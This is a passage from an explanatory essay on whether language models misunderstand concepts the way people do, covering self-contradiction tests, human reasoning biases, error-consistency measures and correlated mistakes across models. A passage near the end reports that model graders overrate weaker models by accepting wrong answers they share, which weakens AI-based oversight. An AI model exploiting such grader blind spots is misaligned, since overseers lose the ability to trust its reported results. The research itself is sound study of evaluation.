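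Some of the other failures may have been slips in carrying out a sound idea. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave models a written arithmetic procedure and two numbers to apply it to, so there was no concept to misinterpret. Average accuracy still fell from 63 per cent with 5-step procedures to 20 per cent with 95-step ones.

### Whether people would do better

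Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no human would define a rhyme scheme correctly and then produce such a bad rhyme. But they didn't give the tasks to any people, and a pupil could easily memorise the definition of a haiku and still miscount syllables. Philosophers have long distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, traces this distinction to Gilbert Ryle's 1949 work.

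Psychologists have made similar observations. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) draws on Anderson's account, in which people acquire a skill by practising until the facts they have learned turn into a procedure. On this account, a student who has only read about equilibria should be able to define one before being able to construct one. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people read explanations of an AI system's behaviour and felt they understood it, but predicted its decisions poorly in new cases. The parallel is only partial, because these people hadn't shown that they could explain the system themselves.

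If people can define a concept without being able to use it, its definition is not a keystone, and the models' failures are not potemkins as Mancoridis and colleagues define the term. Their framework would still hold, but the rates they measured would no longer show that models misunderstand in ways people don't.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They simulated harder keystones that required up to four correct classifications as well as the definition, and credited a model with understanding if it then answered ten more questions correctly. The share of concepts that models understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with all four classifications. They consider this a modest gain and evidence that longer exams won't solve the problem. But ten correct answers out of ten is a high standard. A decent student might have roughly an 85 to 91 per cent chance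 of getting each question right. At 85 per cent, the chance of getting all ten right is only 20 per cent, and at 91 per cent it is 39 per cent.

Mancoridis and colleagues also reply that the tasks were not too hard for people, and give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. The rhyme and triangle examples are convincing, but they were picked to make this point, so we can't infer from them how many of the other failures are equally strange. Researchers could settle this fairly easily by asking people to define the 32 concepts, giving the three tasks to those who succeed, and comparing their mistakes with the models'. A later section describes studies that compared people's and models' mistakes on other tests.

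### Models that contradict themselves

A person who thinks haiku follow a 5-8-5 syllable pattern will write a 5-8-5 poem and later accept it as a haiku. GPT-4o rejected its own rhyme, so it can't have been applying one wrong interpretation throughout. To measure how common such inconsistency was, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept. They then asked each model, in a separate query, whether each of its own examples was a true instance.

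They doubled the rate of disagreement, as before, and called the result incoherence. It ranged from 0.02 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, which means that the models contradicted themselves between 1 and 32 per cent of the time. On game theory, Claude 3.5 scored 1.04, slightly worse than if it had tossed a coin. (This is different from error-incoherence, which compares a model's repeated answers to the same question.)

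Results like these are hard to fit into the formal framework, which gives each model a single function f. If a model writes by one standard and judges by another, it has no single interpretation to compare with the correct one. "Misunderstanding" may then be the wrong word, since it implies a consistent but incorrect interpretation.

The same idea led to a test that needs no human graders. It starts with a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects. If the model answers correctly, it writes five more questions on the same concept and answers them. It also writes a subtly wrong version of each answer, then grades the answers itself. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer incorrect.

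The average score was 0.62, again after doubling, so the models gave the wrong grade 31 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues describe this as a lower bound on the true rate of potemkins. A model that rejects its own answer must have been wrong either when it answered or when it graded. But the test misses the mistake when a model accepts its own wrong answer, so there should be more mistakes than it finds.

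This reasoning assumes that every grading mistake reflects a misunderstanding of the concept. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates failures to produce a fact, such as answering "London" when asked for the capital of France, from failures to verify one, such as rejecting the statement that the capital is Paris. A grader could fail to verify a correct answer because it made an arithmetic slip or applied its instructions too strictly. Mancoridis and colleagues told their grader to accept an answer only if the reasoning was also completely correct. The deliberately wrong answers are another weak point. If a model tried to add a subtle error but left the answer true, a grader that accepted it would be right but counted as wrong.

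Doubling causes a further problem. Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of its answers wrong and, independently, misgrades 10 per cent of them. It will reject 18 per cent of its own answers (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), just under the 19 per cent of questions on which it makes at least one mistake. Doubling raises its score to 0.36, the same as Claude 3.5's and almost twice the 0.19 for which it is meant to be a lower bound.

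### The gap in later models

The study included some models trained to reason at length before answering, and they contradicted themselves much less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 for incoherence, compared with about 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training. But R1 was no better overall at using concepts. It failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks, compared with 36 per cent for V3, and did worse on the automatic test. Writing a simple example of one's own choice is easier than repairing someone else's text as instructed, so reasoning may have removed only the easiest contradictions.

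Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on the leading models of late 2026, though several studies from that year look for the same gap in other ways. The most careful, *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), takes questions from Korean tests and lists the knowledge each one requires. A model then writes new questions that need the same knowledge but more judgement in applying it. The easiest original questions can be answered by recalling a rule, while the hardest require the solver to work out which of two or more plausible rules covers the case.

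As these matched questions demanded more judgement, the share of three Korean models' errors that came from misapplying knowledge, rather than lacking it, rose from 37.3 to 76.9 per cent. Some of the eight models' failures persisted even when Kim and colleagues put the knowledge in the prompt. This is good evidence that knowing a rule and applying it are separate abilities in models. It doesn't show how often models fail this way, because Kim and colleagues started from questions most of the Korean models had got wrong and kept only new ones that a weaker model also got wrong. People also find it hard to decide which of two rules applies.

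Singh tested GPT-4.1-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, which reasons before answering, on a classic model of competition in which firms choose where to locate and what to charge. On three of the questions, the models had to work out hidden facts about a market, such as a rival's costs. Both models identified the right strategy far more often than they carried it out. Across 135 graded answers, with and without extra instructions, GPT-4.1-mini turned the right principle into a correct result only once. When Singh told the models to state the principles, then make predictions, then decide, the gap closed completely for GPT-5-mini but not for GPT-4.1-mini. An instruction about the order of work is unlikely to teach a model a concept it lacks, so GPT-5-mini had probably failed to use what it knew, though three questions are too few to conclude much more.

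Models may also fail to notice that a concept applies. *KWBench* (2026) sets professional tasks that contain a strategic conflict but do not mention it. The best model failed 72 per cent of them. Models often produced well-organised analyses that answered the wrong question. Asking models to define the relevant concept would not have revealed this problem, because the question would have named the concept.

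The gap between stating and using has therefore probably narrowed on simple tasks such as finding a rhyme, but in 2026 it remained on harder ones. Researchers disagree about whether it is permanent. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that explain perfectly how to compare decimals but don't reliably rank 9.9 above 9.11, and attributes this to the way such networks represent symbols and learn procedures. *InvestPhilBench* argues that training on text can't supply the practice that turns facts into skills. But developers now also train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding success, which is a kind of practice. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026), training brought the answers a small model tended to produce closer to those it judged correct. On one prompt, the correlation between the two rose from −0.24 to 0.75.

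Models can also apply a concept better than they can state it. In *Beyond Prediction* (2026), models saw labelled examples described by seven or eight attributes, only some of which determined the label. They predicted the labels of new cases more accurately than their stated concept would have allowed, because their statements tended to include nearly every attribute. When the researchers gave them the correct concept, they could apply it much better, so stating it had been the harder part. People often speak their first language correctly without being able to explain its grammar, and a test that relied on definitions would underrate them too.

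## The view that people fail in the same ways

Mancoridis and colleagues measured models against an imagined person who can use every concept she can define. Real people often don't meet that standard, because irrelevant details affect their reasoning. Few would conclude from this that people can't reason, so on this view the same unevenness shouldn't count against a language model either.

### Mistakes that educated people make

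The psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. In one version, the cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Only a D paired with another number would break the rule, so the correct choices are the D and the 7. Most people choose the D but then pick the 3 instead of the 7, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. According to the magazine Nautilus, more than 90 per cent of Wason's subjects got a version of this task wrong, and one said they were unhappy with their choice but would make it again.

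Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* that even academic mathematicians get the abstract version right less than half the time. Many more people succeed when the cards stand for drinkers and show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. They correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

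People also judge arguments by whether they believe the conclusion. Suppose that all students read, and that some people who read also write essays. Many people accept that some students must therefore write essays. Far fewer accept the argument if "write essays" becomes "are professors". Neither version is valid, because the readers who write essays or are professors need not be students. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, found that both belief and logic substantially affected people's judgements, and that belief had more influence when the argument was invalid. Participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

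People can also state a rule and then misapply it, as models did in the study by Mancoridis and colleagues. Gary Lupyan's *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) reports that some educated adults classify 798 as odd, with or without time pressure, even though they can state the rule for even numbers. A sizeable minority think 400 is more even than 798. *Even or odd* (Barncard, 2013) describes another of Lupyan's experiments, about a contest that was open only to grandmothers and gave every entrant an equal chance of winning. People still tended to favour a 68-year-old with six grandchildren over a 39-year-old with a newborn grandchild.

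Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems like Wason's and new syllogisms (arguments with two premises, like the one about students), and gave them to people and to several models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. People and models both generally did better when the content supported the logic. The syllogisms that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even among syllogisms of the same type.

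### Everyday questions about cause and effect

Studdiford and Lupyan tested ordinary knowledge of what causes what. They wrote 433 short questions, each with two possible answers, and put them to 142 people and 46 models. Each person answered 55 questions. People's accuracy averaged 0.71, compared with the 0.50 expected from guessing.

In one question, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say where Chicago is now. It is still north, since turning around doesn't move Ali or Chicago. Another question replaces Chicago with a painting. People answered 64 per cent of compass-direction questions correctly when they involved distant places, and 58 per cent when they involved nearby objects. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting brings to mind a room, where people seldom think in compass directions, while a city brings to mind a landscape in which north stays fixed.

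Other changes of wording had much larger effects. When told that some coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79 per cent of people correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1 per cent said that the stew gets colder. This may have more to do with how people interpret a story than with how they reason about causes. Readers expect a storyteller to mention the stove for a reason, and people heat stew on a stove more often than coffee, so those who read about stew may have assumed that Ali was cooking. If so, the word "stew" was useful evidence of what the writer meant, and the answer key is too strict.

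Inattention can't explain all the mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan asked a second group some questions twice, giving the group's size as 70 in one place and 49 in another. Accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, and getting a question wrong the first time multiplied the odds of getting it wrong again by 3.84. People also wrote justifications for their wrong answers. The 3.84 is hard to interpret, though, because it requires a comparison with questions that people first got right, and the description of the procedure mentions repeating only the ones they got wrong.

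The models' mistakes followed much the same pattern as people's. The questions fall into 22 groups, by topic and by whether they ask for a cause or an outcome. Across these groups, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly one model, Gemma-4-12b, preferred the right answer. The open models' mistakes still resembled people's after Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for how common the wording was, so the likelihood effects that McCoy and colleagues describe don't fully account for the resemblance.

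Gemma-4-12b matched people best but scored only 0.61, whereas DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.87. The two stronger models resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people often make. The argument from shared mistakes therefore applies to less of models' behavior as they improve, and it doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes are human ones. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote longer reasoning on the questions that people found harder, so question difficulty was somewhat similar for the model and for people, even where their answers differed.

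To find out what produced the resemblance, Studdiford and Lupyan looked at attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They changed a question in a way that should alter the answer, such as "north" to "south", or in a way that shouldn't, such as "painting" to "mountain". Then they copied one head's activity from the changed question into the model's run on the original, and measured how far the answer shifted. They classed a head as abstract if it mattered more for changes that should alter the answer, and as content-sensitive if it mattered more for changes that shouldn't.

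Switching off the content-sensitive heads made Gemma-4-12b's answers much less like people's. Switching off the abstract heads reduced this resemblance less than switching off random heads did. The content-sensitive heads also mattered most across the 15 models Studdiford and Lupyan examined. They conclude that these models answer like people because they match patterns, and that people probably match patterns too. The experiment intervened only on models, so the claim about people rests on the resemblance between their answers and the models'. General damage to the model could also explain part of the result, because switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced accuracy too, and these heads tend to be in early layers, which later layers depend on.

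### Shared mistakes as evidence of reasoning

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found a similar resemblance but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The reader has to decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the ringing phone is the better explanation.

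Arthur gave 160 such items to eight models and to 120 people, who each got 40. People were right 82.5 per cent of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8 per cent on items that it got wrong. Since people averaged 78.8 per cent, R1 must have missed only about 17 items, so the lower figure comes from few items. The other models showed the same tendency. When at least three-quarters of the models failed an item, people scored 48.7 per cent.

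Arthur argues that a model that had memorised the items would have scored close to 100 per cent, and that mistakes like people's suggest the models were reasoning about the problems. But a model could have memorised only some of the answers, and Arthur accepts that the items may have been in the training data. The answer key may also be unreliable. The dataset's makers deliberately kept pairs of explanations that an earlier language model could not easily tell apart, and people split almost evenly on the items that R1 missed. Some of those items may have no better answer, in which case people and models would both "fail" them even if they reasoned differently.

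### What would decide between reasoning and pattern matching

We would expect a model to make the same mistakes as people whether it reasons, matches patterns or imitates them. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a model might copy people's faulty inferences from its training text. It might also develop the same bias toward believable conclusions independently, because most of what people write is believable and expecting this helps the model predict text. Researchers could train a model on text without the faulty inferences and see whether the bias still appears. If it didn't, human-like mistakes would be a sign of fluent imitation.

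Comparing people's and models' wrong answers could help, but Arthur's items and those of Studdiford and Lupyan had only two options, so a person and a model that missed the same question had to give the same wrong answer. Wason's task is more informative because it allows six pairs of cards, five of them wrong. Lampinen and colleagues found that models chose the tempting wrong pair, such as D and 3, less often than people did, and more often included a card like F, to which the rule doesn't apply. Some of these differences shrank when they scored the models' answers differently.

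A more direct test is to weaken the influence of content and see how the model's answers change. They should improve if the model has a sound procedure that the content was interfering with, and get worse if it relies on pattern matching.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, did this with syllogisms. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models they tested, judged validity correctly when it answered immediately and when it reasoned in writing first.

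| Type of argument | Answered at once (%) | Reasoned first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 |

The content effect here is the average of two gaps: the advantage of a true conclusion when the argument is valid, and the advantage of a false one when it is invalid. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect from 0.348 to 0.096, and from 0.213 to 0.014 in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. The written reasoning could itself be a longer chain of matched patterns, but if so, the chain barely depended on content.

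Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias. They averaged the model's internal activity when it called arguments valid and subtracted the average when it called them invalid, to get a direction in the space of possible activity. They found a direction for true and false statements in the same way. The similarity of the two directions was between 0.53 and 0.64, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Pushing the activity in the "true" direction could change the model's verdict on validity. When they corrected for the overlap, the content effect shrank and accuracy rose.

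So on syllogisms content seems to interfere with a real sensitivity to logical form, whereas the models that Studdiford and Lupyan tested did worse without their content-sensitive heads. Both results could be right, because a syllogism's validity doesn't depend on what dogs are, while predicting what will happen to soup requires knowing about stoves. The methods also differ, since switching off a whole head removes much more than correcting one direction does.

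### Competence and performance

In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. When content disrupts a sound procedure, performance falls short of competence. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall and drop toys because their hands are clumsy.

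*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines a machine's competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. This definition doesn't assume that a model knows things as a person does. Millière and Rathkopf object that researchers readily attribute a model's successes to something other than competence but seldom attribute its failures to something other than a lack of competence.

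Studdiford and Lupyan resist this excuse for people's mistakes because the mistakes are consistent and predictable. But limits on performance can also cause consistent mistakes. Sentences with several clauses nested inside one another reliably confuse native speakers, and the usual explanation is limited memory, not ignorance of grammar. Studdiford and Lupyan also accept that people who get the painting question wrong can step back and see their mistake, as one would expect if they had the competence.

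Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, each with a case from computer vision:

- Give machines human limits. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat can make a program call it a dog, though people see no difference. When researchers designed the changes to fool programs that viewed the picture through a simulated retina, the cat began to look like a dog to people too.
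- Give people machine limits. Programs label some meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from a short list agreed with the programs more often than chance.
- Fit the task to each. People recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a certain size, when they abruptly fail. Programs seemed to get worse only gradually, but the patches had come from tests on people. With patches chosen for programs, the programs failed abruptly as well.

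Some tests of language models have also been unfair. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models hadn't. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

A comparison between models and people can also be unfair because it overestimates people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses "anthropofabulation" to mean scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. Someone makes this mistake if they expect a model to ignore the difference between Chicago and a painting without checking whether people ignore it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses whether it is fair to discount people's performance errors while counting all of a model's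 errors.

### When a failure still counts

Without some limit, this defence would explain away any evidence against any system. Suppose a solver without an ability gets a two-option question wrong half the time, and a solver with the ability gets it wrong 40 per cent of the time because the format is confusing. A wrong answer then multiplies the odds that the ability is missing by only 1.25. If a clearer format reduces the 40 per cent to 5 per cent, a wrong answer multiplies those odds by ten. A performance excuse is therefore a reason to run a better test, and failure on that test is much stronger evidence of a missing ability than failure on the original test.

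Firestone gives an example of networks failing where people succeed, even in a fair comparison. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. People learned one such problem from about six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Blurred vision could not explain the gap, people and networks chose between the same two labels, and nothing about the shapes obviously favoured people. Firestone concludes that these particular networks lacked something people have.

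In other cases, the dispute is over which skills count as part of the ability. Some models solved puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but did worse when the researchers shuffled the alphabet. One side took this as evidence that the models couldn't reason by analogy. The other replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly. That is a reasonable excuse for failing at analogies, but it wouldn't work for the shift cipher, where counting positions is the task. If the excuse is right, a model with a tool for counting should recover on the shuffled alphabet.

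Millière and Rathkopf suggest looking inside the model to see whether the failure comes from the parts that produce its successes or from something that interferes with them. Where that isn't possible, a tester can remove the suspected obstacles one at a time, for example by letting both the person and the model draw a map or write out each step of the painting question. Studdiford and Lupyan's retest gave people no such help, and it scored the open models on their immediate preference between two answers, which left no room for written reasoning. The results therefore describe quick judgements. If a model drew a correct map and still placed the painting south of Ali, the error would be much harder to explain away.

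## Do models and people fail on the same questions?

Two solvers can have the same accuracy on every group of questions and still miss different questions within each group. Raw agreement, the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, mostly reflects accuracy, because two good solvers will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. If each is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both will be right on 90.25 per cent of questions and both wrong on 0.25 per cent, so they will agree on 90.5 per cent. If each is right half the time, they will agree on only 50 per cent.

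### Error consistency

In 2020, Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann introduced a measure that corrects for this, in order to compare image-recognition networks with people. Error consistency is how far two solvers fail on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂, solvers with unrelated mistakes will agree at a rate of

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

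If they actually agree at a rate of c_obs, their error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose two solvers answer 200 questions with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7. Their chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If they actually agree on 0.81 of the questions, κ is 0.19/0.38 = 0.5. They then miss 31 questions in common, whereas solvers with unrelated mistakes would miss about 12 in common.

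A κ of 0 means that two solvers' errors overlap no more than chance would predict, and a κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions. Solvers with different accuracies can't reach 1. The two in the example could agree on at most 90 per cent of the questions, for a κ of 0.74. A solver that makes no mistakes has a κ of 0 with any solver that makes some. So as a model approaches a perfect score on a test that people find hard, its κ with people has to fall towards zero, whatever method it uses.

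A positive κ doesn't require a shared method either. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each solver correctly answers 95 per cent of the easy ones and 50 per cent of the hard ones. Even if their mistakes within each half are unrelated, κ is about 0.25, because both fail mostly on the hard half.

The formula also uses only whether each answer was right, so two pupils count as agreeing even if one answers 1/2 + 1/3 with 2/5 and the other with 4/6. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that this overestimates how similar two solvers are. One remedy, misclassification agreement, applies the same chance correction to the wrong answers given on questions that both solvers missed.

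### Recognising distorted pictures

Some photographs on the web are blurred or grainy, so a model that copes with blur may simply have seen a lot of it in training. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that models were unlikely to have seen before. One rebuilds a picture from small tiles cut from other photographs, and another covers it with stickers. Nineteen people sorted 11,400 of these pictures into 16 categories, such as "dog" and "chair". The best model averaged 67.5 per cent correct across the distortions, compared with 55.2 per cent for the best person.

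The models' κ with people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45 (the main text gives 0 to 0.4). Li and colleagues conclude that the models rival people by using different strategies. Results on the sticker pictures support this, because some models did better than people even when the stickers hid most of the object, probably by using the remaining background.

The κ values are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues calculated them over mild and severe distortions together, so some of the overlap could arise because severe distortions are hard for both people and models. They also had only one person's answer for each picture, so they could not measure how closely two people's mistakes match.

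*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by using older experiments in which several people saw the same pictures, and by treating each type and strength of distortion separately. It compared these people with 31 image-recognition models, none of them a recent chatbot. No model's overall pattern of mistakes resembled people's nearly as closely as people's resembled one another's.

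Different models made the most human-like mistakes depending on how difficult the pictures were. Convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches, made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers under moderate distortion, but the order reversed under severe distortion. Models trained on pictures with captions made human-like mistakes most consistently. When the distortion was so strong that people were guessing, their mistakes stopped matching one another's, so such pictures can't show whether a model fails as people do.

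Xu and colleagues also found that people can fail on the same pictures without making the same mistake. When contrast was very low, people largely failed to recognise the same pictures but gave different wrong answers. With one of the other distortions, people's failures overlapped less, but two people who missed the same picture often gave the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that some distortions create a "false lead", making an object look like one particular other thing.

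In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including more recent ones, on several visual tasks. In one task, the models had to name the object in each of 80 black silhouettes, which ten people had named in an earlier experiment. The people were right 71.9 per cent of the time, and 34 of the models did better. The average κ between two people was 0.489, which Athreya and Malladi treat as a ceiling. Only four of those 34 models reached it: Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.

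More accurate models tended to have a higher κ, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Some newer models were more accurate than their predecessors but less human-like. Claude Opus 4.6 named 62 silhouettes correctly and had a κ of 0.589, while Opus 4.7 named 65 and had a κ of 0.329. These figures imply that people correctly named about 22 per cent of the silhouettes that Opus 4.6 missed, but 40 per cent of those that Opus 4.7 missed. The difference in accuracy is too small to explain much of the drop in κ. But the two models made only 18 and 15 mistakes, so a few silhouettes could change the result. GPT-5.4 Pro, by contrast, was both more accurate and slightly more human-like than GPT-5.

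The human ceiling is an average, and people varied widely around it. The κ between two people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Athreya and Malladi also compared each person with the other nine, and the least typical person scored 0.313. Of the 23 commercial models, 22 scored at least that well against the group. A model that scores below 0.489 is therefore less typical than the average person, but its mistakes may be no stranger than an unusual person's.

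### Choosing the same wrong option

Multiple-choice exam questions allow a closer look at the wrong answers. For *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) collected 3,202 four-option questions in subjects from mathematics to reading comprehension, along with the share of students who chose each option. They gave the questions to ten Llama and Qwen models of very different sizes.

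When a model answered incorrectly, it chose the students' most common wrong answer between 49 and 59 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. The models were less good at predicting how popular each wrong option was. For the five larger models whose figures Liu and colleagues tabulate, the correlation between the probability a model gave to a wrong option and the share of students who chose it was only 0.28 to 0.37.

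It is hard to say whether 59 per cent is high, because Liu and colleagues don't report how often real students who get a question wrong choose the most common wrong answer. They give an example in which 30, 20 and 15 per cent of students choose the three wrong options, so 46 per cent of the students who get that question wrong choose the most common wrong answer. If real questions are like this one, the models chose the most common wrong answer about as often as students who had made a mistake, or slightly more often.

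The resemblance also depended on the format. Liu and colleagues repeated the test by having each model rate the text of each answer without seeing the other options. The models then favoured the students' most common wrong answer only 39 to 44 per cent of the time, and the correlations fell to between 0.13 and 0.18. Liu and colleagues suggest that the lettered format is closer to what students do, since students compare the options. Alternatively, some wrong options may look right beside the others, which could attract a student or a model with no particular misconception.

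Larger models made far fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were only slightly more like students'. The smallest Qwen model got 1,781 questions wrong, and on 52 per cent of them it chose the wrong answer most common among students. The largest got 435 wrong and chose that answer on 59 per cent of them.

### Mistakes that models share with one another

Language models also often make the same mistakes as each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of these questions, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. One model from Google and one from the company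 Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose models that miss a question choose the three wrong options 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. Two of them choosing independently would match 54 per cent of the time. To allow for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave ten tests to 38 models, asked every question five times, and used the other 36 models to estimate how often any two would match by chance. The remaining overlap averaged about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Their measure combines missing the same questions with giving the same wrong answers, so some of this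 overlap may come from questions that are hard for every model.

Both 2025 studies found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Their measure corrects for accuracy and counts different wrong answers as disagreement. The overlap increased with accuracy on both tests they examined. Kim and colleagues found the same trend after accounting for whether two models came from the same company.

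Goel and colleagues do not establish the cause of the trend. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of it, and it was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Faulty answer keys could also contribute. If 2 per cent of the keys are wrong, they account for about 5 per cent of the answers marked wrong for a model that scores 60 per cent, but about 40 per cent for one that scores 95 per cent. Good solvers would then appear to share mistakes because they had all given right answers that were marked wrong.

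Models probably also share errors because developers train them on much of the same web text. Two students who revise from the same faulty textbook will make the same mistakes, even if one memorises it and the other works through every example. Similarly, if a dozen models all say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, they may have learned it from similar pages, so their agreement doesn't show that they reason alike or that any of them reasons.

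Tieman and Markou have some evidence that shared mistakes come from a general similarity between models. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together, which works better when the texts share patterns. They then removed any similarity that came only from using the same characters equally often. On the ten tests, the pairs of models with the most similar writing had an average overlap in mistakes of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for the least similar pairs. The prompts had nothing to do with the test questions, so a shared approach to a particular kind of problem is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The result is only a correlation, and it doesn't show which part of training the models had in common.

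Shared mistakes also make it risky to use one model to mark another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model tends to overrate weaker models when marking them, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, marked against an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. An error analysis that relies on such a marker will tend to miss the mistakes most common among models.

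### Models trained to make students' mistakes

The main objection to using overlap as evidence of understanding is that a good imitator would copy people's mistakes along with their correct answers. Developers can also train a model to make human mistakes, which is useful for training teachers and writing exam questions. *Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) describes a way to do this without collecting mistakes from real students.

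Ross and Andreas train one model to simulate students and another to diagnose them, use both to produce better examples, and repeat the process. To produce an example, a model generates a wrong answer to a mathematics question. For instance, it might give the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 as 17 instead of 27. It then proposes a misconception that would lead to that answer, perhaps that the range is just the largest number, and works through the question as a student with that misconception would. If it arrives at 17 again, the misconception probably explains the answer, so the example gets extra weight in training.

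The tests used real questions for which teachers had written the wrong options and described the misconceptions behind them. The training improved accuracy at simulating students by up to 9 per cent and performance at inferring misconceptions by 15 per cent. The method's wrong answers also matched the teachers' more often, with a 64.6 per cent gain in precision. Without this training, models were much worse at simulating students' errors than at solving the problems correctly. Learning to produce correct answers therefore doesn't automatically teach a model to imitate people's mistakes.

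A model that simulates Nora, who adds the numerators and adds the denominators, will answer 1/2 + 1/3 with 2/5 even if it can add fractions correctly. Its mistakes would overlap almost completely with hers, so a tester couldn't use them to judge whether the model itself understands fractions. The tester can check for this by asking the model for the correct answer. The mistake should disappear if the model was only imitating Nora and remain if the error is the model's own.

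Overlap is more informative when the question is new and has many possible wrong answers. If a model is trying to be right and answers 7/23 + 5/19 with 12/42, it is unlikely to have copied that answer from a web page or reached it by luck. It has probably added the tops and the bottoms, as Nora would. It may have learned this rule from pupils' mistakes online, but it is still applying the rule to new numbers.

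A lack of overlap between models' errors and people's is also weak evidence about understanding. The models that recognised objects behind stickers differed from people partly because they succeeded where people failed. Different mistakes suggest that a model uses a different method from people, which could be better or worse than theirs.

An imitator that made all the usual human mistakes and no others would meet the condition that Mancoridis and colleagues set for using human exams on models, so for that purpose it doesn't matter whether a model's mistakes come from imitation. The distractor study can't show whether models meet the condition, because its questions offered only wrong answers that a test writer had thought of.

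## Are a model's mistakes stable or random?

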